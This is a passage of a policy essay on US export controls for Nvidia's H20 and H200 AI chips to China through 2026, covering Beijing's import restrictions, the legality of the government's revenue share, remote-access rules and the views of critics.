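- Officials, or people close to Huawei, wanted to discourage companies from buying H20s because they feared that Nvidia would take Huawei's customers.
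- China was putting pressure on Nvidia so that it would lobby Washington for more concessions, perhaps on high-bandwidth memory.

Schneider thought several Chinese ministries were probably pursuing different aims, much as American agencies were. He also saw an obvious bargaining tactic, since Nvidia had chips to sell and this was a good time for China to demand a lower price or an extra security check. If China seemed not to want the H20, Americans might also see less harm in selling it. He warned against falling for this, because "the demand is not going anywhere", and he didn't expect the warnings to stop Alibaba from buying.

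### What China actually bought

Nvidia sold almost no H20s to China after the reversal. In November 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, reported about $50 million in H20 sales for a quarter in which she had thought billions were possible. She said large orders never came because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

Supply may have been part of the problem at first. The April ban had forced Nvidia to cancel orders and give up its manufacturing slots at TSMC, according to a Reuters report quoted by the website ARPU. But Nvidia had also written off $4.5 billion in H20 stock and purchase commitments, so it must have had far more than $50 million in chips to sell. Official pressure is a better explanation. Leicht notes that the Chinese government followed its H20 warnings with a ban on the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip.

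The H200 is a second test, because it is much more powerful than the H20 and Washington approved its sale to ten Chinese companies. In ChinaTalk's December episode, Schneider joked that the Ministry of State Security might save the day by deciding the chips were a CIA plot, but called this "a longshot". Beijing did restrict imports. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the government was withholding approval for large shipments, even though Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

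Several large internet companies still obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Even if all ten approved companies had received that many, the total would be only a sixth of the stockpile in Hong Kong. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation, about half of what it had earned there from H20s in early 2025. It then stopped shipping them. Kress, by then interim chief executive, gave no reason. The United States had issued new export rules the day before she spoke, so Beijing's restrictions may not have been the cause.

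As Schneider expected, Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, but he was wrong that they would be able to buy them. He treated Beijing's warnings largely as negotiating posture and underestimated how far the government would go to enforce them. Miller came closer when he mentioned that Nvidia might win approval from Washington but not from Beijing.

The outcome supports Heim's view on dependence. Lutnick's plan required China to accept American chips in large numbers, but the Chinese government chose to leave its companies short of chips. Heim had predicted roughly this from Intel's experience. Intel could still sell processors in China, but he said its share was falling because Beijing had told government offices to buy Chinese ones.

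If Beijing turned the chips away to protect Huawei, as Miller's second explanation has it, then Chinese officials agreed with Huang and Goldberg that Nvidia's sales would hurt Huawei. AsiaOne says the H200 restrictions were meant to reduce dependence on American technology, which is consistent with that explanation. Even if Huang was right about how sales would affect Huawei, the policy would still have failed because China could refuse to buy.

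Supporters of the sales can also blame the April ban for Beijing's campaign against the H20. Chinese companies bought the chip freely throughout 2024, and the campaign came after Washington had shown that it could stop the supply overnight. Leicht thought the American reversals had already endangered the strategy, but that a firm commitment to inference exports might still repair the damage. Nobody can test whether a steady supply would have kept China buying. China had been pursuing self-sufficiency for a decade, so it would probably have bought Nvidia's chips for longer but still replaced them eventually.

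## What was wrong with the 15 percent payment, and who else objected?

Someone could support selling the H20 to China and still object to the government taking a cut of the sales. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* separates the national security argument from the argument about the payment. Heim connected them on ChinaTalk, where he said "Money doesn't help you." He thought the administration had accepted harm to national security in exchange for cash.

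### What the United States could have asked for instead

When Washington planned limits on chip sales to friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland, critics complained that it was splitting a European trade bloc. Heim said the answer then was that the limits were a matter of national security and not a trade deal. That answer is hard to give once the government earns a percentage of each sale.

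Heim told ChinaTalk that people like him would happily give up the H20 for "a beautiful deal" that improved American security in some other way, but he didn't think revenue could make up for a loss of security.

Schneider suggested that, as concessions, China could scuttle some submarines or stop "messing with the Philippines". He found it "wild" that the H20 didn't seem to be part of the trade talks, and thought Trump had approved the chip because Huang "got to him". He also noticed that Trump had called the licence requirement a "restrictive covenant", a term from real estate.

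Beijing probably wouldn't have conceded much in exchange for the H20. Chinese officials were warning companies about the chip within weeks of the reversal, and they had reportedly asked instead for high-bandwidth memory, which Heim thought was worse to give up. Beijing might have made a smaller concession than submarines, but the H20 gave Washington less leverage than Schneider implied.

Schneider also suggested spending the money on security, by buying drones for Taiwan or helping BIS track down smuggled chips. He put Chinese demand for the H20 at $10 billion to $15 billion, so 15 percent would have been $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion. BIS's entire 2024 budget was about $191 million, so spending the money there could have helped a great deal.

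Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under Biden, said the payment arrangement "creates perverse budgetary incentives" for agencies to issue harmful licences "because they want the cash", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Schneider's plan to fund BIS from the payments would have made this problem worse, because BIS issues the licences. Spending the money on drones for Taiwan would have been safer.

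Heim's main request, a limit on the number of chips, avoids this problem. BIS could impose the limit through the licences it was already issuing. A revenue share instead gives the government a reason to allow more sales, because it earns more with every chip Nvidia sells.

### Renting China the computing power

Heim drew on Trump's real estate language for his other proposal. Owners often rent out property instead of selling it, he said, and the United States could do the same with chips. Chinese companies would connect remotely to data centres in the United States or the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia would still make money, a cloud company such as Microsoft might too, and the United States would keep more control.

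How well this works depends on how much the cloud company knows about its users. The cloud company knows which account is using the chips and how much computing that account uses, and it can close the account. American officials have no such control over a data centre owned by Tencent. But the customer that signs the cloud contract may be working for someone else. Inspecting what customers run would reveal more, although those with trade secrets would probably refuse.

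BIS faced the same difficulty when it wrote rules for selling the H200 in January 2026. Its rules require buyers to screen remote users, and exporters to submit a list of those who are based in China or seven other countries, or owned by companies based there. Such a list helps officials check known customers but does little against a military buyer using a front company.

Renting might still have deterred the users who worried Schneider most. He told Alperovitch that training models in Malaysia was "only 10%-annoying" and that the main reason to want chips inside China was to do sensitive work.

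The proposal does less to address competition in AI. Heim worried mainly that H20s would add to China's total computing power, but rented chips also add to it and may be much better than H20s. Technopolis News reported in November 2026 that every leading Chinese model showed signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which China can't legally buy. An export lawyer it quoted thought some of that training might have happened in data centres outside China. Even if the United States stopped renting out chips, customers would keep the models they had already trained on them.

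Washington has since restricted this option. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure from the 2023 chip rules. At 989 teraflops on 16-bit numbers, an H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

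Smaller rentals remain legal. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) also reports an exemption for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Large rentals under Heim's alternative now need government permission, just as chip sales do.

### Was the payment legal?

The 15 percent payment faced two legal obstacles. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. The Constitution's Export Clause bars the federal government from taxing goods exported from any state.

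The stronger objection to the 15 percent payment is that the act bans licence fees. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that a share of revenue from licensed sales is plainly a fee for the licence. Trump's description of the payment as the price of a "release" supports this. The act shields most BIS decisions from ordinary court review, but Dong argues that judges can still step in when an agency breaks a specific prohibition.

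The constitutional objection is less certain for the H20, because Nvidia has the chip made in Taiwan and ships it from there. Dong acknowledges that some cases apply the Export Clause only to goods leaving American soil, and that the Supreme Court hasn't settled the question. If the clause applies, the government could defend the payment as a fee for a service. But such a fee has to roughly match the service provided, and a percentage of sales doesn't.

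The administration mostly defended the payment as good business. Trump said he wanted the money for the country, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test", according to Brady (2025). *Taking 15% Cut of Nvidia's China Sales Creates New Risks* quotes Nvidia as saying, "We follow rules the U.S. government sets". It also quotes Jeremy Iloulian, a trade lawyer, who said it was hard to tell whether the payment was an export tax without knowing more about the agreement.

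The government's best protection against a lawsuit was that the companies paying the money did not want to sue. Harrell expected Nvidia and AMD not to challenge a deal they had agreed to. They also had little to gain from suing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) points out that the government could refuse the licences if a court struck down the payment.

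The government seems never to have put the 15 percent payment into a regulation, and there is no public sign that it collected any money. It had little to collect, since Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter after the deal, and 15 percent of that is $7.5 million.

The administration was more careful when it approved H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25 percent payment. Since January 2026, H200s bound for China have had to travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing by an independent laboratory. The government charges a 25 percent import tariff when the chips arrive, and Nvidia can then export them to China. Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security.

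This formally separates the payment from the licence, but the tariff exempts almost every domestic use, so it may apply only to chips on their way to China. The Congressional Research Service notes that critics could accuse the administration of arranging imports to charge a tariff on them. Supporters can reply that Nvidia could avoid the tariff by making the chips in America, and that courts have usually given presidents some deference under Section 232. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a different law, on economic emergencies, doesn't authorise tariffs, but noted that Section 232 does.

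The new route strengthens the government's position on licence fees but weakens its position on the Export Clause, because the H200s are shipped from the United States.

Dong thinks many others could sue, including rival chip companies, cloud providers, AI developers and states that lose corporate tax revenue. For most of them, though, the harm comes from the licences rather than the payment, so a court could strike down the payment and leave them no better off. Dong responds that Trump wouldn't have approved the licences without the payment. The Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain who could bring such a case. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in January 2026, but they asked only to see its records.

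### The other critics, and the companies that stayed quiet

Many people besides ChinaTalk's speakers opposed the sales. In late July 2025, 20 security experts and former officials wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to reverse the decision to resume them. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, signed the letter. The letter made much the same technical argument as Heim.

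John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, also opposed the sales. He later warned that the revenue share would encourage the government to license technology that helps Chinese AI. Liza Tobin, who had worked on China at the National Security Council, asked whether Lockheed Martin would next sell F-35 fighters to China for a 15 percent commission. Trump himself had compared the chips to fighter jets, which he said the United States sometimes sells to other countries with 20 percent less capability. Schneider pointed out that those buyers are allies.

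Critics whose main concern wasn't China also objected to the payment. The libertarian Cato Institute objected that a president was imposing a tax without Congress. The Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank, thought licence decisions should rest on "the best national security analysis available" and that letting revenue influence them was a bad mistake.

Trump's answer was that the chip was obsolete. Nvidia's was commercial: a spokesperson hoped the rules would "let America compete in China and worldwide".

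Most AI companies said nothing, which Miller found odd because the sales would help their Chinese competitors. He named Anthropic as the exception. He hadn't heard from OpenAI, and the big cloud companies had not spoken up.

Heim thought other AI companies kept quiet because they were afraid of Nvidia. "If you speak out against them, Jensen's going to get you," he said, referring to Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang. Anthropic could speak more freely because it was moving to chips from Google and Amazon. Heim said many conversations with people at these companies had confirmed that this was part of their thinking. His account is plausible, since Nvidia decides who gets scarce chips, but it rests on private conversations that others can't check. It also doesn't explain why Google, which designs its own AI chips, kept quiet.

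By December, Schneider told ChinaTalk, companies including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business had begun to push back. They supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would make chip companies serve American customers before selling to countries such as China. Schneider agreed with Heim that fear of losing access to Nvidia's chips had kept them silent. But the bill also offered them priority in buying chips, which opposing H20 sales did not.

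Congressional negotiators left the act out of the annual defence bill that month. Alperovitch said Huang had "killed" it, though he thought supporters might still revive it.

### From the H20 to the H200

In August, Trump had already raised the possibility of selling China a version of Blackwell, then Nvidia's best generation of chips, with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. Heim thought such a cut would achieve little because chips improve so much each generation that even a Blackwell chip at half performance would be about twice as good as Huawei's chip.

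On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he had chosen the H200 instead, the best chip of the generation before Blackwell. Earlier that day, the US attorney in southern Texas had announced an operation that intercepted $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Schneider opened ChinaTalk's emergency episode with a toast to the attorney.

Alperovitch called the decision "a disaster" and compared it to selling supercomputers to the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Like Heim, he could have understood trading the chips for something the United States badly wanted, such as rare earths. But he said China hadn't asked for the H200 and "We are getting nothing for it", in effect treating the government's 25 percent as worthless. Schneider saw no clear concession from China beyond continued soybean purchases.

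He was also newly worried that American buyers would lose out. Nvidia already had H20s in stock in August 2025, but it would have to make more H200s, which Dong notes use the same TSMC production processes as Nvidia's newest chips. Alperovitch said US government agencies had told him they couldn't get enough chips for inference.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into a rule in January. The bureau now judges applications to sell chips like the H200 to China case by case, whereas before it refused them by default.

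The Commerce Department licensed 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) says it did so within six months. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

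That is close to the million H20s that Heim had considered far too many, and the H200 has the same computing power as the H100. If all the licensed chips were H200s, they would have nearly six times the computing power of a million H20s. Tencent and its subsidiaries got permission for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after they got their licences.

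Far fewer chips reached China. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take limited deliveries in August but required them to keep most of their licensed chips outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

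Even so, the government's share may have been large. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports $2.4 billion in sales in the quarter before Nvidia stopped shipping. If the government charged 25 percent of the full price, it earned about $600 million that quarter, roughly three times BIS's 2024 budget.

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that November, so the sales lost their most effective advocate. The new rule on remote access, which closes off China's access to rented chips, came out the following week. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Bessent's Treasury had been promoting the revenue share little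 more than a year earlier.

The rule left the January policy on the H200 in place. As of December 2026, BIS can still approve sales to China case by case, but Nvidia's forecast includes none.
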